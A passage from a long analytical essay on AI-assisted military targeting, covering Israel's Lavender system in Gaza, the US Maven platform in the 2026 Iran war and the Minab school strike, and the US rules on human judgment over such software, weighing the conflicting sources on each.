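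Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the IDF describes how the tools should work, while the officers describe how people used them after 7 October. Analysts built the tools to organise intelligence, but in the anger and haste of the first weeks, officers came to treat the tools' suggestions as confirmation. Elliott also notes that the IDF never explicitly denied the 20-second review.

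Elliott argues that the targeting was rushed, citing air force announcements that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would allow each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target. That is short, but much longer than 20 seconds. Many of those early targets also came from a bank that officers had researched before the war. The first 100 hours ended more than a week before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists, so the figures are weak evidence of how officers used the lists. In a comment on the article, Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected that a lawyer doesn't need to review every file in a large war, and that Elliott had accepted anonymous sources uncritically.

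The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan offer a different way to reconcile the accounts. According to Elliott, they say that Lavender and the Gospel are used only at a very preliminary stage, and that their recommendations then go to a "target room", where lawyers and more senior intelligence officers analyse them and sometimes send them back. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name might therefore never have seen the substantive review.

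A later team may have reviewed targets' identities, but two of Abraham's main sources, A. and B., had served in a target operation room. B. said that after his check there was permission to bomb, subject to an examination of collateral damage. One source had personally authorised strikes on hundreds of homes. Such a review would have helped only if the team had better evidence than the first officer. A lawyer who reads "confirmed militant" in a file can judge whether the law allows a strike on a militant, but can't tell that the phone belongs to the militant's brother.

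Kingsley's explanation, that units differed, is the most convincing. At least eight officers said the amount of verification varied. Some units would confirm that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Both sides could then be describing something real, since careful and careless units would have worked under the same standing procedure.

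Another problem is that Kingsley describes Lavender as a database and assigns the automated work to other systems. Those systems matched a phone's location to its owner's address and recorded its calls, which Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to. Six officers said that the databases sometimes held outdated information. If Lavender was mostly a record of earlier intelligence work, an officer who accepted a listing was deferring to colleagues as much as to an algorithm. The listed man would be in the same danger, but this would be a less clear case of delegation to AI.

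The officers' dates also conflict. Abraham's sources say the sweeping approval came about two weeks into the war. E., one of the six, said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Another source said the tracking programs took in everyone marked by Lavender a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, the army approved the lists around the time it stopped the mass bombing of the junior militants on them. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered the dates, but nobody can reliably say what share of the early deaths Lavender contributed to.

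### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Israeli-made film *NAZA*, shown at the Venice festival in September 2026, has since added testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence whistleblowers. The Israeli army rejected their testimony, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), an openly partisan article, reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments as the film nears its global release.

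Twenty-four witnesses are harder to dismiss than six. But because they are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how many had already spoken to Abraham or the Times, so adding the numbers together could count some people twice.

Lawyers and researchers have drawn firmer conclusions from much the same facts. In an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That finding depends on how the army used the software, which outsiders still can't inspect. In *Gaza*, a summary of its 2024 findings, Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could not document when or where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI, a British defence think tank, judged in *The Israel Defense Forces'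 Use of AI in Gaza* that the tools had served speed more than accuracy, but added that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

### Did the machine decide, or the commanders?

Many critics of the bombing dislike the idea that a machine was responsible. The technology journalist Brian Merchant says in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that the problem is that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch similarly says that people decided how the army used the systems. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI supplied targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

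A lot of evidence supports this reading. Commanders decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. They allowed officers to bomb suspects at home and set how many civilians could die with each one. If the officers are right about the sample, the army also knew that about one name in ten was wrong and accepted that error rate. One source said that "mistakes were treated statistically". Automation bias is a poor explanation for what the officers did, because they were following instructions.

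The timing also supports this. Kingsley reports that the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to attack the lowest-ranking fighters at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, within hours of Hamas's attack and about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. The air force used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days, and commanders pressed for more.

But commanders could not have named the targets themselves. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and didn't know who they were. The generals chose to attack low-ranking members of Hamas, and the software determined who counted as a member. That classification was what mattered for the man with his brother's phone, and by the officers' account no person made it.

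The claim that commanders chose the error rate is also weaker for the later lists. Commanders approved a system that had scored 90 percent in a sample. If officers then lowered the threshold on slow days and nobody measured the results, commanders had not chosen the new error rate, because they did not know it. The officer who added 1,200 names to a tracking program said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision, and that people at high levels were not making such decisions.

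If the testimony is accurate, both readings are partly right. Commanders set a deliberately permissive policy and are responsible for it. In the units that accepted a listing as proof, they also let the software choose which individuals to target. Officers say they had approval for this delegation, so it was deliberate within the army, but it was de facto relative to the IDF's published account, in which an analyst independently examines every target.

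### What is known of Israel's written rules

Israel's rules on civilian harm changed quickly. Before the war, many strikes went ahead only if officers expected no civilian deaths, and the limit seldom reached ten. Kingsley reports that the order of 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger a combined 500 civilians a day, and the military removed that cap two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered civilians, except those on the most senior commanders.

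The IDF acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It had told the Guardian that its legal practice and policy on who counts as a lawful target "did not change during the course of the war". Both statements can be true, because a military can keep the same legal definition of a target while allowing its officers to attack many more of the people who meet it.

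The most important rule for delegation is the Intelligence Directorate's standard operating procedure, which requires a human analyst to identify each target. The IDF says this procedure binds all its intelligence officers and that it updates the text as needed. Its statement summarises the procedure but doesn't reproduce the text or date any revision, so outsiders can't tell whether the wording changed in October 2023. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, before the war several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would approve it.

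None of the officers said whether the approval to adopt Lavender's lists was a written order, an amendment to the procedure or a spoken instruction from commanders. If it was a written order, a rule did change, in a document that the public has never seen. If it was only spoken, officers were departing from a procedure that still required them to examine each target. In the October 2026 version of its statement, the IDF says that the regulations in force do not let any technology identify targets in place of humans.

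## Maven, the Iran war and the Minab school strike

The dispute in Gaza was over whether software had chosen the people whom officers approved for attack. In the American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, officials credit software with the speed of the bombing but say that human commanders made every decision to strike. On the first day, a US missile hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike resulted from an error that people had made years earlier. It is less clear why nobody caught the error, and whether reliance on AI was part of the reason.

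### Maven's growth since 2017

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help intelligence analysts, who typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. In May testimony to a House subcommittee, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer recalls that engineers expected image-recognition models to search the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The models could do this, but analysts still had to work across disconnected systems. The Maven team therefore sent engineers to work beside military users and build a single system around their daily work.

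Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the casualty-recording group Airwars, dates the models' arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, citing Katrina Manson's book about the project. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and 30 percent of the time in snowfall.

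Maven also played a part in an attack during the October 2019 raid in Barisha, Syria, that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The software detected a vehicle that American analysts had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection was correct and a person made the decision to attack, but most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, so without the software there might have been no attack.

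By May 2026 Maven had more than 50,000 users, and people from front-line operators to the president could see the same display. Stanley told Congress that such systems had already been shown to work and that the question now was how to extend them to more than three million users.

### What the language models did

Maven also uses language models. Albergotti's (2026) Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Anthropic's Claude as a component that quickly scans and summarises relevant documents. A person familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude gave The Independent a similar description and said that deciding which targets to strike was a human job.

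The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats a claim from earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The military struck about that many targets that day, so the figure may reflect the output of the whole system rather than Claude alone. The system also includes image recognition and ranking algorithms, and works alongside target lists that people had compiled over decades.

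At least one model besides Claude was involved. In June 2026, after the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over safeguards, the department's chief digital and AI officer submitted a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Just Security, the officer stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That could mean Grok proposed targets or edited briefings.

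A language model that only summarises can still determine an officer's decision if its summary omits the one report that matters and the officer reads nothing else. There is no public account of a language model summarising the file on the Minab school.

### More targets for each analyst

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That averages about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and 430 a day over the month. According to Just Security, the first day's total was ten times what the military could process before Maven.

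Ten times as many targets would mean ten times as many per analyst only if the number of analysts had stayed the same, and nobody has published staffing figures. Stanley implies the number of analysts grew little, since he contrasts Maven with Iraq and Afghanistan, where "scaling operations meant scaling people". He also says Maven cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Albergotti writes that hours or days of work were condensed into minutes. These figures presumably describe different steps, and none measures how long anyone spent checking a target.

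An analyst who handles ten times as many targets does not necessarily think less about each one. In a hypothetical case where gathering data took 90 percent of an analyst's time and Maven eliminated that work, the analyst could handle ten times as many targets and think about each for as long as before. But Maven probably did not eliminate all the gathering, and commanders may use any time it saves for even more strikes.

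Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, formerly of the State Department, said leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Airwars examined whether Maven's arrival made American strikes safer for civilians. The study by Shabibi, published with The Intercept in November 2026, uses the group's records of alleged US strikes in Somalia. It compares the two years before Maven reached the Baledogle air base in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the study's figures, and the deaths per strike below are calculated from them.

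| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the rise in that average accounts for only about 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, chance could fairly easily produce a difference of that size.

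Earlier in 2017, before Maven arrived, President Trump had also loosened the restrictions on strikes in part of Somalia by designating it an "area of active hostilities". Some of the "before" period therefore already fell under the looser rules, though commanders may have taken months to make full use of them. Airwars also can't tell which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses it. The Intercept acknowledges that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

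The study therefore doesn't show that Maven killed more civilians, but its more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence in Somalia that Maven reduced harm, is fair. The looser rules could have hidden an improvement in accuracy, but in that case anyone claiming that AI made strikes more precise needs other evidence.

### A school with a military label

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post's analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and identifies an outdoor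 play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

The US military's records still listed the building as part of a naval facility. The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

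The imagery used was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, it should already have shown the wall and the play area, and its age would be only part of the problem. It may be that nobody looked at the imagery, or that somebody looked at the playground under the label "naval facility" and did not recognise it.

*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua of a CNN report, gives the fullest account of the days before the war. Pentagon leaders were pressing lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts first updated the mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Information on many lower-priority sites, including the one in Minab, was still old when the campaign began, in some cases by ten years. The MIDB and MARS databases both carried warnings that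 staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it, but senior commanders disregarded them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings appeared within the platform that staff used to develop targets.

Nobody has said publicly who approved the strike or what that person saw. Albergotti's sources say the compound would normally have been a deliberate target on a list that Central Command had built up over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for image-recognition software to compare old and new pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

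It is also unclear whether the target skipped vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies, or whether vetting failed too. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

At least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy that morning, according to Airwars (2026). A video that the research group Bellingcat authenticated shows a Tomahawk missile hitting next to the school. ProPublica points out that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

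Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. The lower figure is Airwars' minimum, as of October 2026, based on an effort to identify victims by name and reconstruct their families. Airwars also recorded at least 95 wounded. NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public (2026), gave at least 165 deaths in March, and Livingstone gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 adults, whereas Livingstone's 168 is a total for all the dead. Bloomberg's later investigation counted at least 123 children. Airwars' count is probably the best minimum because it rests on individual names, but it may leave out people nobody could identify.

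### People, staff cuts or software

Albergotti's article appeared on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, when many critics were blaming AI. His sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, instead blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site already on file. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have exposed it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

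Later reports agree with his sources that the error began with old intelligence. His claim that AI would have caught it is harder to assess, because nobody is known to have run such a check.

Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, reports that the investigators blamed old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts, and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, which the newsletter itself describes as one of several failures.

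The Pentagon had cut the staff responsible for preventing such strikes by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, as *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) also reports. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

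Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

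These accounts mostly explain different things and could all be true. People created the false record, the remaining staff expected software to notice that it was false, and a commander approved the strike. The official emphasis on human decisions is the least informative of the three, because a person also approves the strike in every case of de facto delegation.

How much difference AI made remains in dispute. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned the faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed, with fewer opportunities to verify it, though AI did not necessarily create that intelligence. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, similarly questions whether "human error" can be separated from systems that shape how people process intelligence.

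Old records can cause such strikes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, whose new location was missing from target databases. But if the military could have processed only 100 Iranian targets on the first day, commanders might have left a low-priority base for later, and analysts might have updated its file by then. Commanders might also have struck the base on the first day anyway. Maven made the pace possible, but leaders ordered it and could have had the files updated first.

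In the most serious reported failure, commanders overrode correct warnings from the databases, which also complicates the idea that people deferred to machines. Other staff may still have relied too much on Maven, which is a separate system from the databases.

### The five conditions at Minab

| Condition | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than 1,000 targets in a day and pressure to supply them quickly, but the target had been on file for years | Probably short for the final review, though nobody has reported how long it took |
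| Independent information | Current imagery and public listings existed, but the analyst's note did not reach commanders | Failed in the final review, though commanders had a warning that the file was old |
| Competence | Few civilian-harm specialists remained, and a former Maven chief says targeting had withered as a career | Weakened across the organisation, unknown for the people who reviewed this target |
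| Authority | Commanders could have postponed or removed the target | Present for commanders, unknown for analysts |
| Freedom from penalty | Leaders wanted targets quickly, but no report describes punishment for withholding one | Cannot be judged |

The missing information is the clearest failure, but not the only one. A reviewer who saw only an old file marked "naval facility" could not have found the school by studying that file more carefully. The commanders who bypassed the warnings didn't know that the building was a school, but they knew that the information needed checking and could have ordered a check. They also had the power to hold the target back and didn't use it.

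Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to lead Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. This suggests a shortage of competent reviewers, but not that the people who reviewed this file were incompetent.

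Some indirect evidence about penalties comes from a 2025 episode recounted in Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting the president. After CNN reported the assessment, the White House and the defense secretary were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. An analyst who remembered this might have hesitated to give superiors unwelcome news, but the episode concerned damage assessment, and no witness has connected it with the choice of targets in 2026.

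The counterfactual test also has a mixed result. A script that approved every entry on Central Command's list would have approved the school, so the reviewers added no protection in this case. But they deferred to a record that people had written years earlier, and nobody has shown that AI nominated the school or raised its priority.

There is a stronger case that staff delegated the search for errors. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some relied on Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, although the company that built Maven says this was not its responsibility. The apparent mistake at Minab was the reverse of the Army's mistake with Patriot, when it assumed that operators would catch the software's errors but did not prepare them to do so.

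### An inquiry that nobody has published

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts usually review all relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources call the delay unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They say Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still attacking Iran could not learn from them.

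A US official gave CNN a different explanation. He said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. The investigators submitted their findings in April. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end". More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final account, and in July President Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The closest thing to an official admission is Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

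Whether the strike was unlawful depends largely on facts in the unpublished report. Administration officials have said that the United States would never deliberately target a school. Lawfare discusses the legal meaning of calling the strike a mistake, since the law distinguishes a deliberate attack on a protected building from one made in error. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, cited by Völkerrechtsblog, also requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to confirm that a target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

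*When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis from March, pointed to the outdated label and the lack of a check against current imagery. Later reports about bypassed warnings make the strike harder to defend. A commander with no reason to doubt a file may have made an honest and reasonable mistake, but that is much harder to argue if the commander knew the file needed checking and had time to get a new image. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still examining whether the available evidence established a violation, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

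### More AI checking

The military changed its procedures without waiting for the report's release. The Yeshiva World reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also draw on more public information about civilian activity near a target, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

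Palantir says the new functions can flag mistakes "that human review missed". This suggests that Maven had lacked the check some staff were counting on, or at least had not performed it adequately, though it doesn't prove that the software was at fault in February.

The changes could do a lot of good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 planned targets are really schools or clinics, and that the software flags eight of them along with 92 genuine military sites. Reviewers with 50 hours could then spend half an hour on each flagged target instead of three minutes on every target, and would be much more likely to save the eight. The two the software missed might get less attention than before, because reviewers would think those targets had already passed a check.

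Public information is especially useful here because it doesn't come from the old database. A map listing or a photograph of children in a playground could contradict a military label that every internal file repeats. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If a reviewer rejects a target and nobody changes the record, the target can reappear on another list. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence will cause more deadly errors.

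More checking by AI also doesn't replace the civilian-harm specialists. AI can compare thousands of buildings with recent images, but it can't argue that a strike should wait, as a specialist whom commanders take seriously can. The database warnings were a crude form of automated checking, and commanders went ahead despite them.

### What Congress heard

Congress has struggled to find out how the military used AI in the war. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the House's defense leaders did not know how it was being used on Iran. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said he was nonetheless confident a human was in the loop. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to the defense secretary in March with questions about AI and the Minab school strike, and about two dozen Democratic senators later demanded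 the investigation's findings.

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab is good evidence that approval alone doesn't catch a bad target. It is weaker evidence about AI, since a paper list with the same wrong label could have led to the same strike. The unreleased investigation could clarify AI's role if it records how long reviewers spent on the site, which Maven functions they used and whether anyone asked for a newer image.

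## What the written rules say and when they changed

Suppose the captain from the flour warehouse spends 20 seconds on each of the software's nominations, long enough to check the address against the no-strike list, and approves nearly all of them. Whether she has broken a written rule depends on which documents apply to her and how precise they are. Many of the American documents changed in 2026 or were supposed to change that year, and the Pentagon has not released its new targeting doctrine.

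### Directive 3000.09

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter issued the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2012. Its stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The update created a working group to support the officials who review weapons, clarified which office does what, and incorporated the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in February 2020. The 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 text dropped the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

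Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, they verify that the design can allow for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they verify that the interface, doctrine, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. So the weapon must have doctrine before troops receive it. If Maven is not a weapon system, this requirement does not apply to it.

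Other requirements cover semi-autonomous weapons too. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. The services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. The interface must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. A Patriot console built to that standard might have saved Lieutenant White in 2003, since the tactical director apparently didn't know that readying a launcher would fire it.

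The deputy secretary can waive either or both senior reviews for urgent military need, as Breaking Defense points out. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the reviews are in practice.

None of the glossary's 17 entries explains "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats defended that vagueness, and a single fixed standard would indeed cause trouble. A ten-minute minimum review for each target would suit the warehouse, but a ballistic missile would hit a Patriot battery long before the review ended. The Pentagon could still have set different standards for different tasks, with a longer review for fixed buildings than for incoming missiles. Instead, it required the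 conditions for judgment, such as training and usable controls, and left the amount of judgment to the people in charge.

### Whether the directive covers software that only proposes

Besides systems that are not weapons, which may include Maven, the directive exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and unguided munitions.

The Department of Defense directive may still cover the captain's approval indirectly, through its rules on the weapon. If the strike uses a guided missile that counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, whoever authorises its use must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A critic could cite that requirement, although "appropriate" is again undefined. But if the weapon is an unguided bomb, like those Israel reportedly dropped on the homes of junior militants, the directive does not apply even indirectly.

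The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use software for "cuing potential targets to operators" and for prioritising selected targets. Maven does much the same work. The directive's requirements for testing and interfaces would apply to such software inside a launcher's control station, but there may be no such requirements for the same functions on a headquarters screen.

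The ethical principles from 2020 are broader. As worded, they apply to AI in general, so they cover Maven whether or not it is a weapon. They call for Pentagon staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using AI capabilities, and for relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. They are also harder to enforce, because they include no number, procedure or test.

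The directive is also meant to prevent unintended engagements, but its definition of them does little about strikes based on bad information. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", including unacceptable collateral damage. This covers weapons that depart from their operators' intent, as Patriot did over Karbala. If the captain approves the warehouse and a missile hits it, however, the engagement was intended, even if the building was full of flour. On the same reading, the strike on the Minab school was an intended engagement of a building that somebody had labelled wrongly.

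### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the order implied that the department was reassessing its earlier restraints.

By then, contracts had also become a source of written rules. A company that sells access to a model can set conditions stricter than the law or the directive. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes Anthropic's demand that the military promise not to use Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets by themselves. Anthropic also objected to domestic mass surveillance. When the company rejected contract changes that would have removed these safeguards, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented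 coercive actions against it in February and March.

The military case for the Pentagon's position is obvious, since a commander does not want to discover during a war that a supplier considers an operation a breach of its terms of service. The case for the company's conditions is that requiring uses to be "lawful" rules out less than it seems to. The law of war requires feasible precautions before an attack but sets no minimum time for reviewing a target, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies at any time. Without the supplier's conditions, little else would prevent legal but reckless uses of a model.

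Neither outcome would have affected the captain. Anthropic's condition on weapons concerned attacks without human approval, and she approves every strike.

Maven's formal status changed during the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported on 21 March that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had written a memo with plans to make Maven a "program of record", which brings stable funding. Every combatant command was already using Maven, and the war with Iran was three weeks old.

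### The memorandum of 5 June

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and required the defense secretary to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

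The short instructions for the update require it to take account of fast-changing AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command and existing operational authorities. The memorandum never mentions human judgment. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors use AI with little regard for it. A section on accountability makes commanders responsible for specific obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans, but none concerning the people on a target list.

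The White House defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Like the 2023 directive, this requires only that an ability exist. The captain is able to reject the warehouse, at least formally, and belongs to the chain of command that AI is supposed to respect under the memorandum. A force could therefore comply fully with the memorandum and still approve targets in 20 seconds.

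Some less prominent provisions could help reviewers more. Within 120 days, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to develop an AI curriculum that covers the technology's limitations and submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The memorandum is also meant to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The administration presumably wrote this with suppliers like Anthropic in mind, but it should also make it harder for a vendor to quietly lower the confidence score a building needs to appear on the captain's screen.

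A classified annex was due within 90 days as well. If it includes rules on targeting, the public may never see them.

### A senator's questions and a missed deadline

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze how changes might put American troops at risk. He warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system into killing friendly forces or civilians, and so push a host country to expel American bases.

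Two of his six numbered questions went beyond the existing directive. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and which civilian-harm staff were working on the risks of such systems. The second question was pointed, because the Pentagon had made deep cuts to those staff. He wanted answers by 26 June.

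NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to an argument in Washington about whether the government had adequate guardrails for bombing with AI. As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may have finished it and kept it internal, although it cleared the 2023 version for public release. Until a new version appears, nobody outside can know whether it covers decision-support software or how it treats human judgment, so the captain should be judged by the 2023 version.

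### The defense bills

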